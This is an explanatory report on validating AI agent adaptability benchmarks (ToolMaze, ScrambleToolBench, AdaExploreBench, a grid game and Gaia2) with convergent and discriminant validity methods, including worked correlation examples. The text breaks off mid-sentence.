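# Checking tests of AI agents' adaptability against one another

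## How tests can be checked against each other when outcomes are missing

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an AI model, usually a language model, to pursue a goal by taking actions, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, such as by running code, using outside software services or sending messages to other agents. A typical agent receives a request, such as repairing a program or rebooking a flight. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this process until it finishes or stops.

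An AI agent's adaptability is its capacity to keep pursuing a goal when the environment changes or is unfamiliar. For example, a command that worked yesterday may return an error today, or a colleague may move a meeting while the agent is arranging travel around it. An adaptable agent notices the change and finds another way to proceed instead of repeating the step that failed. Nobody can observe adaptability directly, so test designers infer it from behaviour on tasks they have chosen, and the inference can be wrong. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Several research groups now publish tests of agent adaptability, each using its own narrower definition of the word.

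The most direct check on a test of adaptability would be to compare its scores with what agents later do at work. Evidence that scores predict results outside the test is called predictive validity, a form of criterion validity, and hardly any exists for agents. Researchers can instead compare the tests with one another. Two tests of adaptability should broadly agree about which models adapt well (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of other skills (discriminant validity). Psychologists have used this pair of checks since the 1950s on measures of personality, attitudes and intelligence.

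### Why outcome data are scarce

Agents rarely meet serious obstacles. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median turn (the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for anything to change. Users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience, and about 5% of those interruptions are due to changed requirements, so such a change interrupts roughly one turn in 220 to one in 400. This estimate is rough because it leaves out changes users make between turns and changes no user announces, such as a renamed file or a broken service. Still, anyone comparing how two models cope with changed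 requirements would have to sift through hundreds of ordinary turns to find each useful case.

The records are also private, held by the companies that run the models and by their customers, and even the companies see only part of what happens. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data and relied on Claude to classify it. They could not reliably join separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, or tell whether a financial trade that an agent ordered took place or was part of an exercise. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, so large collections exist, but the company was again analysing its own product. Checking an adaptability test requires outcomes for many models from several developers on comparable work, which no single developer's logs can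 provide.

Developers also often replace a model within months, and they change the harness (the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and prompts) even more often. *AgentPulse* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in deployment, notes that benchmarks measure an agent at one point in time, while products change through frequent updates. A record of outcomes that takes a year to collect may describe a system that few people still use.

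Researchers therefore often lack the outcome data they want. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that rankings of agents should be trusted based on how well they predict later performance. For agents in industrial maintenance, it suggests measuring how often operators override the agent, how many incidents the agent prevents, and how many false alarms it raises, but the paper has no data connecting rankings to any of these outcomes. The latest International AI Safety Report, a review that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes the same gap. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, the report warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

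### What a test score is made of

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) started from the observation, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, that part of the variation in any test's scores comes from the construct, which they called the trait, and another part comes from the way the test is given or scored, which is called method variance. For example, people who rate teachers on several qualities tend to give a favoured teacher high marks for all of them. Ratings of a teacher's intelligence and voice quality can therefore correlate at 0.63, more because of how people rate than because the two qualities go together in teachers.

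Agent tests also differ in method. Some set tasks in a terminal, where the agent types text commands, and others in a simulated phone with messages, contacts and a calendar. A model trained extensively on command lines may do well on any test set in a terminal, whatever skill the test is supposed to measure. The simulated people in a test are also part of its method. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports an experiment on retail tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

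Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are when it is repeated. For an agent test, a researcher can run the same set of models through it twice and correlate the two sets of scores, or split the tasks at random and correlate the scores on the two halves. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and convergent validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between measures of a construct that use methods as similar as possible, and convergent validity is agreement between measures that use methods as different as possible. Agreement between two versions of a terminal test with different tasks but the same tools and scoring program is near the reliability end, even if the versions have different names.

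A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with those of tests meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness were at least as strong, and mostly stronger. The scores therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as separate from mental alertness. A proposed measure of adaptability has the same problem if its scores follow those of any other hard test for AI models.

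If two adaptability tests that both run in a terminal correlate strongly, the cause may be that both measure adaptability or that both use a terminal. One pair of tests cannot separate these explanations. To do that, a researcher needs to measure at least two constructs, each with the same two or more methods.

### The matrix, block by block

Campbell and Fiske arranged the results in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. Here, each correlation is computed across models. It is 1 when the two tests' scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other.

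The example below and all its numbers are invented. The two constructs are adaptation and document search, and the two methods are terminal tasks and a simulated phone. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Adaptation, terminal | Document search, terminal | Adaptation, phone | Document search, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, terminal | (0.90) | | | |
| Document search, terminal | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
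| Adaptation, phone | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Document search, phone | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

The four reliabilities run down the diagonal. The correlations between different constructs measured by the same method are next to them. Campbell and Fiske called these the heterotrait-monomethod values (different trait, same method), and both are 0.45 here. Each method's reliabilities and its heterotrait-monomethod value form a monomethod block, so there is one block for the terminal and one for the phone.

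The lower left quarter of the table is a heteromethod block, which contains the correlations between terminal tests and phone tests. Its diagonal, called the validity diagonal, shows the correlations between tests of the same construct by different methods, which are 0.60 for both adaptation and document search. The values off the diagonal, called heterotrait-heteromethod values, are the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method. These are 0.25.

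Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for reading such a table:

1. Tests of the same construct by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to make further study worthwhile.
2. They should correlate more strongly than tests that have neither construct nor method in common.
3. They should correlate more strongly than tests of different constructs that share a method.
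4. The constructs should stand in the same pattern to one another whichever method is in use, so that a pair that is close under one method is also close under the others.

The first criterion concerns convergence, and the other three concern discriminant validity. In the invented table, the two adaptation tests correlate at 0.60, which is well above zero, above the 0.25 for tests that share neither a construct nor a method, and above the 0.45 for tests that share only a method. The criterion about patterns can't be applied because two constructs form only one pair, which leaves no pattern to compare. It would need a third construct, such as arithmetic or long-term planning.

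The table also gives a rough measure of how much a shared method raises the correlation between two tests. The terminal test of adaptation correlates at 0.45 with document search when the search test also runs in the terminal, and at 0.25 when it runs on the phone. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.20 is due to the shared method.

If the correlation between the two terminal tests rose from 0.45 to 0.75 and the other correlations stayed the same, the adaptation tests would still converge. Their correlation of 0.60 would also still exceed the 0.25 for tests with nothing in common. But it would now be lower than 0.75, violating the requirement that a shared construct should count for more than a shared method. A model's adaptation score in the terminal would predict its document search score in the terminal better than its adaptation score on the phone. An analyst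 who saw only the 0.60 would miss this problem. The phone tests would still pass, at 0.60 against 0.45, so the fault is probably in the terminal tests. Many of the terminal tasks may depend on the same few commands, causing models that don't know them to fail at both skills.

Failures of this kind were common in the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected. A 1937 study measured hunger and thirst in rats using an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at 0.48. The wheel hardly distinguished hunger from thirst, since its scores for the two drives correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with its own repetition (0.83 and 0.92).

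### What the criteria leave open

Passing all four criteria is weaker evidence than it may seem. Campbell and Fiske accepted agreement between two clearly different methods as a minimum for convergence, but no number of comparisons is enough to fully establish discrimination. The invented table can show that adaptation differs from document search, but not whether it differs from planning, persistence or speed. Distinguishing a construct from one that is obviously different proves little. In Campbell and Fiske's example, a researcher could easily distinguish social poise from aesthetic interests, but should also distinguish it from leadership.

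Methods can also be more or less independent. A test in a terminal and a test on a simulated phone look different, but both might use the same harness, the same language model as judge and the same simulated user. Correlations in the heteromethod block would then rise together, including the 0.60. To allow for this, Campbell and Fiske judged each validity value by how far it exceeded its neighbours, and not by its size alone. A general rise is still hard to interpret. They discuss verbal and pictorial tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, for which another psychologist attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor. That factor might be real competence common to both subjects, or the multiple-choice format and skill at taking tests, and the data were not enough to distinguish the two explanations. General ability in AI models, the common dimension along which stronger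 models score higher on most tests, is ambiguous in much the same way.

Two tests can also agree because they share a fault. Caban points out that when all raters score the same distorted simulation, high agreement among them shows only that they saw the same distortion. The same applies to whole tests. Caban cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed one set of airline booking tasks 38% of the time. Two adaptability tests with many such tasks could agree closely because both would reward models that tend not to act.

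A low value on the validity diagonal can also have several explanations. Both tests may be poor measures of the construct, or one of them may measure something else. The construct may also be a set of separate responses to separate situations rather than a single capacity. For adaptability, this last explanation is worth taking seriously from the start, since recovering from a broken command and learning the rules of an unknown game may have little in common. Campbell and Fiske wanted these questions answered before anyone tested the construct's nomological network, the wider theory of how it relates to other constructs and observations.

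### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them. An agent may fail a task on one run and pass it on the next, and with few tasks and few runs such luck moves the whole score. If *r* is the observed correlation and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests, the estimated correlation between error-free scores is

r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

In the invented table, the two adaptation tests correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80. The product of the reliabilities is 0.72, and dividing 0.60 by its square root, about 0.85, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.71. The same correction raises the terminal correlation in the altered table from 0.75 to about 0.83. This is still higher than 0.71, so the altered table still fails the check.

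In other cases the correction changes the conclusion. Suppose the phone test of adaptation had a reliability of only 0.40, perhaps because it contained a dozen tasks and each model attempted them once. An underlying correlation of 0.71 would then appear as about 0.42, below the original 0.45 for the terminal tests. The shared method would appear to outweigh the shared construct because the phone test was noisy. Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one test can exaggerate the apparent method variance in another.

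The formula corrects for random error but not for method variance. It assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated, which would be false if one faulty server disturbed both. It also depends on good estimates of reliability, because an estimate that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

Those estimates are often hard to find for agent tests. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters (one that discounts the agreement they would reach by guessing). Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share is not an estimate for the whole field. Some of the best-known benchmarks in the survey use a fixed scoring rule and have no second rater to compare. Agreement between repeated runs is more useful for these benchmarks,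 but readers can calculate it only if the developers publish the results of each run.

### Why the modern version needs more test-takers

Campbell and Fiske judged their tables by eye. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the criteria but change the statistics used to apply them. They measure each combination of construct and method with several indicators where they can, usually individual questionnaire items, and fit a model that separates what the indicators share from the error in each. The correlations in their matrix are between these estimated underlying variables, called latent variables, so they are already corrected for unreliability. They express each criterion as a difference between average correlations, with a standard error and a significance test.

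The data came from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. The matrix crossed five constructs, including interest in a subject and confidence in it, with five school subjects, which took the place of methods. Correlations for the same construct across subjects averaged 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the correlations between different constructs in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than those between different constructs within one subject. The smaller difference was still distinguishable from zero, with a standard error of about 0.005.

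Nobody can assemble a sample of 18,047 AI models of comparable standing. Marsh and colleagues suggest a cautious minimum of more than 200 test-takers for their approach, with three or more indicators for each latent variable, and agent results meet neither condition. A developer who publishes only an overall score for each test supplies one indicator per test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that only 96 of the 548 model configurations on a large public leaderboard from July 2026 had scores on all twelve benchmarks under study. Many configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings, so there are even fewer independent test-takers. The benchmarks also correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, which leaves little room for any group of them to be distinct from the rest.

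In the invented example, an observed correlation of 0.60 across 200 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.68. With 20 models, the interval widens to about 0.21 to 0.82, which includes every other correlation in the example, even the raised 0.75. A table built on 20 models could therefore meet or fail Campbell and Fiske's criteria by chance.

The choice of models matters as well as the number. Campbell and Fiske noted that correlations involving a trait are lower when the sample has a narrow range on that trait. Two sound tests may therefore agree only weakly when compared on just the strongest current models, because those models differ little on the trait. Adding older and weaker models widens the range, but it also introduces large differences in general ability, which raise every correlation. Studies of AI systems have mostly used simpler versions of the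 method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, adapts three of the original considerations to 56 benchmarks and compares how each benchmark ranks the models.

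## Four agent tests that mean different things by adaptation

Four adaptability tests from 2026 set agents different problems, so there is little reason to expect their results to agree. In ToolMaze, tools fail partway through a task. In ScrambleToolBench, the agent must work out what unlabelled tools do, and some of the labels later move. In AdaExploreBench, a hidden rule for making good decisions changes. The fourth test is a grid game in which both the surroundings and the agent's abilities change.

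### ToolMaze: tools that fail

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a test built from 270 simulated tools, such as ones that look up a stock price or book a flight. Each task is a written request that takes a chain of 5 to 15 tool calls to fulfil. Partway through, a tool fails. An explicit failure produces an error message, while an implicit one produces a normal-looking reply with wrong content, such as a negative price. Either kind can be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

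One task depends on a tool that converts dates and times and has no substitute. If the tool returns a temporary error, the agent should call it again. If the error is permanent, the agent should stop and report the problem, but one model kept calling the later tools. If the tool returns a wrong date, the agent must notice the mistake before it can retry or stop. Other tasks offer a way around the failure. For example, if a source of market prices fails permanently, the agent can switch to another.

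Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on 400 tasks, each without failures and with all four kinds of failure. An agent succeeds if it completes the task, or if it stops properly when no solution exists. A separate recovery rate measures how often an agent that meets a failure responds correctly. The researchers tested the agents with a standard prompt and with one that included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for what to do if they did.

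Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there were no failures, the highest share of any model. Its share fell to 22% with failures and no warning, and to 42% with failures and a warning. The warning also changed the order of the models, as DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9 points without the warning but lost by 1 point with it. Across the nine models, the correlation between success with and without the warning is 0.84, calculated from the published averages, or 0.68 using only the models' ranks. The tasks and failures were identical, so a few lines of prompt were enough to make the two sets of results agree less closely.

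Part of this effect may have little to do with adaptation. The standard prompt tells agents to complete every part of the request and doesn't say that stopping can be correct. On tasks with a permanent error and no substitute, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 9% of the time with that prompt and 60% of the time with the warning, which explains when to stop.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a distinct capability. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a 17.9-point rise in ordinary success but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery. This is weak evidence of discriminant validity, because scores on a harder test of the same ability could also rise more slowly with size.

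### ScrambleToolBench: tools with hidden meanings

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 simulated system tools with meaningless names and no descriptions. Each episode has five consecutive tasks, with at most 100 actions per task. In the first task of one episode, the agent guesses that fn_d588 reads files and gets an error. It tries fn_32e7, which returns a clue to a stored system setting. It then finds that fn_b2b9 reads such settings, gets a passcode and submits it. The next task may need some of the same tools, so the agent benefits from remembering what it has learned.

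In the version with drift, seven of the 28 names move to different tools before each new task. The paper does not state whether the prompt warned agents about this. An agent that has kept a record of the names can recover with few extra calls. Suppose fn_A used to read files and now lists running programs. If the agent's notes show that the program-listing tool used to be fn_B, the agent should try fn_B next, then look up the old name of whatever tool it finds there, and so on. The seven names move in a single cycle, so this search finds the file reader after six extra calls.

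Each task needs four tools. The expected extra cost per task is the chance that at least one of them has moved, multiplied by six:

(1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25

Here C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 extra actions per task and Claude Sonnet 5 used about 32. When Gemini found that a name had moved, it tried the right next name within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since neither had identified all 28 tools before the first move, but both clearly relied on searching.

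Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes with drift, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 18. An episode counts as complete only if the agent submits the exact answer to all five tasks. From the completion rate alone, both models would seem to have understood the change.

Most of the difficulty came from hiding the tool names. Across all 15 models, agents completed an average of 93% of episodes with ordinary names, 32% with hidden names, and 23% when drift was added. Eight of the models completed at most 5% of episodes with hidden names even before drift was added, so their drift scores provide almost no evidence of how they handle change. When Toh and colleagues combined drift with random timeouts and short deadlines, the average fell to 3%.

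### AdaExploreBench: a rule that changes unannounced

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover a rule and then realise that it has changed. In one episode, the agent schedules work in a factory. For each order, it sees eight measurements and chooses one of four actions, from keeping the current sequence to rerouting the order to other machines. A hidden rule based on three of the measurements determines how many points each action earns. Before each of 12 batches of orders, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see what every action would score.

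At first, a long job, falling output on the production line and a long expected machine repair all favour stronger action. After the seventh batch, a forecast of machine downtime replaces the expected repair time, and rising rather than falling output favours stronger action. The prompt includes a notice that the rule may or may not change, but no information about when.

GPT-6 Sol identified the original rule correctly. After the change, it compared two test cases that differed only in the output trend, and the results pointed to the reversal. But it then rerouted an order with sharply falling output and scored −0.33, when resequencing the order on its own line would have earned 0.5. At the end, it named the new measurement correctly but still reported the old direction for output.

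Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 256 episodes. Their main score is 0 for random choices and 100 for always choosing the best action. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and Llama 3.1 8B 8. Seven of the models also took a control version in which the rule never changed. Those seven averaged 38 on the control and 33 when the rule changed, so the change accounts for only about 5 of the 67 points they lost.

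GPT-6 Sol scored about 62 in both versions, but it used 99 distinct test cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it did not. As in ScrambleToolBench, an agent can keep its score up after a change by searching more. The agents' reports about the rule are more informative than their scores. Across all eight models, agents correctly identified 34% of the changes that altered which measurements mattered, but only 11% of the reversals.

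### The grid game: several disruptions at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, placed agents on a small grid where they must collect three key fragments and open a door. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. It can use energy to look further or to reveal hidden squares. The default map has only two visible fragments, so the agent has to get the third from a hidden square or a "rule tile". If the agent has plenty of energy, using a rule tile produces a fragment half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. The agent has to discover these rules by trying.

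Conditions shift every 25 steps, which can make movement less reliable or more costly. Every 50 steps the game moves the agent to a fixed landing square, and it must find its way again. Every 100 steps the agent's actions become less dependable. The prompt includes a warning that the world may change, and an event log records the shifts in conditions, so the agent gets more help noticing changes than in AdaExploreBench.

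Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran five models on 50 maps of each size. On the 6 × 6 grid, Gemini 3 Pro escaped 50% of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both 48%, GPT-5 mini 34% and Qwen3 2%. On the 10 × 10 grid, Gemini 3 Pro led with 38%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 26%, behind GPT-5 mini at 30%. With 50 maps, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so much of this ordering could be due to chance.

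The win rate may also reflect little adaptation. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models won in 23 to 43 steps on average, so a typical win came before the first forced move at step 50 and the change in the agent's abilities at step 100. In smaller experiments with one disruption at a time and only five games per setting, GPT-5.2 almost always won when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because the moves saved it from exploring on foot.

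### The tests side by side

The averages in the table are calculated from the published results. They cover all nine models for ToolMaze, all 15 for ScrambleToolBench and the seven with a stable-rule control for AdaExploreBench.

| | ToolMaze | ScrambleToolBench | AdaExploreBench | Grid game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Tools fail or return wrong data | Names move between tools | The rule that decides which action is best | Conditions, position, hazards and the agent's abilities |
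| Warning to the agent | None in one version, general advice in the other | Not stated | The rule may or may not change | The world may change; a log records shifts |
| Success | Finishing the task, or stopping when it is impossible | Exact answers to all five tasks | Choosing high-scoring actions | Escaping with three key fragments |
| Models | 9 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Average without the change | 61% | 32% | 38 points | No comparable figure |
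| Average with the change | 23% unwarned, 33% warned | 23% | 33 points | 36% on the smallest grid |

The difference between the last two rows resembles an adaptation gap, the main measure in a later test that makes hidden changes to terminal tasks. The difference is 38 points in ToolMaze without the warning, 9 in ScrambleToolBench and 5 in AdaExploreBench. ToolMaze scores therefore depend heavily on the disruption, while scores on the other two depend mostly on whether the agent could learn the environment in the first place. These figures do not show which change is hardest, because the scales differ.

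### Four parts of adaptation

The tests combine at least four abilities.

**Noticing a change.** ToolMaze best isolates whether agents notice a change. After a temporary failure, the right response is to call the tool again, whether the agent saw an error message or a wrong answer. With the warning, agents recovered from 81% of temporary failures that produced an error message and 28% of those that produced a wrong answer. Most of that difference is probably due to agents failing to notice the wrong answers.

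**Finding the cause.** An agent may detect a problem without identifying its cause. In ScrambleToolBench, when timeouts were the only disruption, GPT-5.4 eventually retried 59% of the calls that had timed out. It retried 44% when names also changed and deadlines applied. Toh and colleagues attribute such drops to the difficulty of telling a random fault from a lasting change.

**Revising the plan.** In the date-conversion task, one model recognised that the data were permanently corrupted but did not change its plan, and still called a later tool that needed them. More generally, when failures came with an error message, warned agents recovered from 81% of temporary failures but only 38% of permanent ones, because permanent failures required them to find another route or stop.

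**Learning unknown rules from nothing** requires no change. It accounts for the fall from 93% to 32% in ScrambleToolBench and for much of the difficulty of AdaExploreBench. It is also the main demand in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions.

Learning rules from scratch counts as adaptability in the broad sense, but an agent that is good at exploring a new system could still be slow to abandon what it has learned there.

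### Two mistakes about names

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. A search for "solving puzzles" in *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for finding benchmark questions that concern a given skill, finds a question about counting objects on a desk in one benchmark and a beginner's request for help with a crossword in another. A benchmark's name can also be wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* identifies a bias benchmark that ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Loose definitions make such errors likely. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of what they were testing or gave no definition.

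Reading "adaptation" as the same skill in all four papers would be an example of the jingle fallacy. A company might choose a model for its high AdaExploreBench score and expect it to cope with broken tools, even though no tools break in that test.

The jangle fallacy is to assume that two tests measure different things because their names differ. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on academic subjects. The two may measure nearly the same thing, or stronger models may do better on both for separate reasons. A more likely case among the agent tests is ToolMaze's "explicit-transient" failure and ScrambleToolBench's "stochastic action failure". In both, a working tool returns a temporary error and the agent should try again.

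### What a low correlation would mean

Suppose model A detects 90% of changes but finds a new plan for only 40% of those it detects, while model B detects 40% and finds a new plan for 90% of those. On a test where every change is announced, A would score 40% and B 90%. On a test with silent changes that only require a retry, A would score 90% and B 40%. The two tests would rank the models in opposite orders even if both tests worked perfectly. On a test that required both abilities, the models would tie at 36%.

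A faulty test could produce the same disagreement, and the four tests show signs of several faults: few games per setting, many models scoring near zero, and scoring that depends on advice the prompt leaves out. So a low correlation between any two of them would not by itself be evidence that they measure separate abilities.

Researchers could narrow down the explanation by checking each test's reliability and then comparing the parts that place the same demand on agents. For example, they could correlate recovery from temporary errors in ToolMaze with recovery from timeouts in ScrambleToolBench. If those parts agreed but the overall scores did not, the tests would probably be measuring different mixtures of abilities. If those parts disagreed despite good reliability, the cause would more likely be a difference in method, such as the hidden tool names in ScrambleToolBench.

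### Only two shared models

The published results do not allow this comparison. The four papers cover 35 different models, and only Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in more than one paper. Both are in ToolMaze and ScrambleToolBench, so the other five pairs of tests have no model in common.

Two models are too few for a meaningful correlation, because a straight line always fits two points exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Qwen3.6-27B both in ToolMaze with failures and no warning (26% against 17%) and in ScrambleToolBench with drift (90% against 25%), so the correlation between the tests is exactly 1. The correlation between the points lost because of the change is exactly −1, because Gemini lost more than Qwen in ToolMaze (45 points against 25) and less in ScrambleToolBench (10 against 30).

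Matching related models would not solve the problem. ToolMaze includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ScrambleToolBench includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 35% of the episodes with drift, and Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 100%. Even the same model would have to be run with the same settings, because Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of those episodes at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort.

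A proper comparison would run one set of models, with fixed settings and matching warnings, through all four tests. The research groups have released their code or said they will, so this is feasible. For now, the evidence comes from benchmarks that score the same models on several skills. Gaia2, for example, includes a score for adaptability.

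## Gaia2's adaptability score beside its other scores

Gaia2 tests AI agents on a simulated phone and gives each model separate scores for adaptability and six other skills. Froger, Andrews and colleagues built the phone at Meta (*GAIA2*, 2026). It has twelve apps, including email, messages, a calendar and contacts, which an agent operates through 101 tools. Time on the phone keeps running while the agent works, and messages from other people can arrive at any moment.

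The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, 160 for each of seven scores:

- **Execution:** making a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- **Search:** gathering facts from several apps, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live.
- **Ambiguity:** spotting that a request is impossible, contradictory or unclear, and telling the user.
- **Adaptability:** revising a plan after something changes in response to the agent's own actions.
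- **Time:** acting at the right moment, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes.
- **Noise:** completing tasks despite faulty tools and irrelevant events.
- **Agent2Agent:** completing tasks when other agents control the apps and the main agent can only send them messages.

Each score is the percentage of scenarios that a model passes. The published results cover 14 model configurations from 2025, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had only two more entries in June 2026, and all 16 dated from September 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores here illustrate the method rather than rank current agents. The tasks are still in use, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) includes the Adaptability tasks in its tests.

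### One task with and without noise

In one Adaptability task, the user plans to view a property with a friend, Kaida Schönberger. If Kaida suggests another property or time, the agent should switch to the listing she wants and reschedule. Her reply arrives after the agent has made the original arrangements and reported back to the user, so the agent has to change the booking. All Adaptability tasks follow this sequence of request, action, change and response, and include distracting events that resemble the important one.

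The agent gets considerable help. The request includes a warning that Kaida may want a change and instructions for what to do if she does. The harness also inserts notifications of new emails and messages into the model's context, so the agent does not have to check for a reply. Of the abilities that the four tests in the previous section combine, this task mostly requires revising a plan, with little noticing and no discovery of hidden rules.

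The Noise version keeps the request, Kaida's reply and the correct solution, but makes the phone less reliable. According to Meta's earlier paper on the benchmark, *ARE* (2025), tools fail at random with probability 0.1 by default, and ten random events occur per minute, such as new emails or new products in the shopping app. If each call fails independently, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance of at least one failure. Tools may also have altered descriptions or require different inputs. The agent has to retry failed calls and ignore irrelevant emails while acting on Kaida's message.

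Noise is therefore the Gaia2 score closest to Adaptability, and it also resembles ToolMaze, where tools fail partway through a task. But an Adaptability task requires the agent to change its plan in response to an event, while a Noise task usually requires it to keep its plan despite disturbances.

### Adaptability follows execution most closely

Across the 14 configurations, Adaptability and Noise scores do not correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for ordinary skills. They should if both measured a general capacity to cope with change. The Pearson correlations below were calculated for this report from the published scores.

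| | Adaptability | Noise | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.91 | | |
| Execution | 0.98 | 0.92 | |
| Search | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Adaptability correlates more strongly with Execution than with Noise, and Noise correlates slightly more strongly with both Execution and Search than with Adaptability. Adaptability's other correlations are 0.87 with Agent2Agent, 0.84 with Ambiguity and 0.44 with Time.

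Gaia2's scoring explains much of the 0.98. The verifier, a program that compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, checks each part of a scenario as the agent finishes it. If the agent makes a mistake in the original arrangements, the scenario ends in failure and Kaida's reply never matters. An agent therefore has to pass an execution task before it can show any adaptation, and responding to the change is another execution task.

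The verifier also requires the agent to make exactly the expected changes to the phone. An agent that enters a meeting at the wrong time and then corrects it will fail, because it has made more changes than the reference solution contains. This rule makes scoring precise, and the verifier's results matched human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. But the rule also penalises agents for correcting their own mistakes, which many people would count as part of adaptability.

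Noise overlaps with the other scores differently. According to *ARE*, its tasks come from a smaller set of 160 scenarios that covers all five basic skills (Execution, Search, Ambiguity, Adaptability and Time). *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* used 128 scenarios from that set for four skills, which suggests 32 per skill. Only about a fifth of the Noise tasks would then be Adaptability tasks like Kaida's. Noise correlates at 0.96 with the average of the five basic scores, higher than with any one of them. A model's Noise score may therefore mostly reflect how well it does on a mixture of phone tasks, and only slightly how it handles faults.

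The noise makes the tasks harder. On the smaller set, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31.2% of scenarios without noise, 23.8% with the default noise and 8.1% with the highest level. The drop from 31.2% to 23.8% is a more direct measure of sensitivity to noise than the 23.8% alone. A correlation based on such drops would remove much of the influence of how well a model performs without noise.

Froger and colleagues describe the five basic categories as dominant "flavors" and point out that natural tasks combine skills, so they do not present the skills as fully separate. The scores can still help a developer find weaknesses, but a high Adaptability score is not good evidence of a distinct capacity.

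### Holding another skill fixed

Models that are good at most tasks will do well on both Adaptability and Noise, which could produce the 0.91 correlation even if the two scores had nothing else in common. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores agree after removing what a third score can predict about each. One way to calculate it is to predict each model's Adaptability score from its Execution score with a straight line, do the same for Noise, and correlate the prediction errors. The partial correlation is positive if models that score higher than predicted on Adaptability also tend to score higher than predicted on Noise.

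The same result comes directly from the three ordinary correlations. With A for Adaptability, N for Noise and E for Execution, the formula is

r_AN·E = (r_AN − r_AE × r_NE) / √((1 − r_AE²) × (1 − r_NE²))

With the correlations taken to four decimal places, the numerator is 0.9090 − 0.9772 × 0.9232, or about 0.007, and the denominator is about 0.082, so the partial correlation is about 0.08. Once Execution is held fixed, almost none of the agreement between Adaptability and Noise remains. Rounding the correlations to two places would change the answer to 0.11, because the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

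Putting Search in place of Execution gives a very different result:

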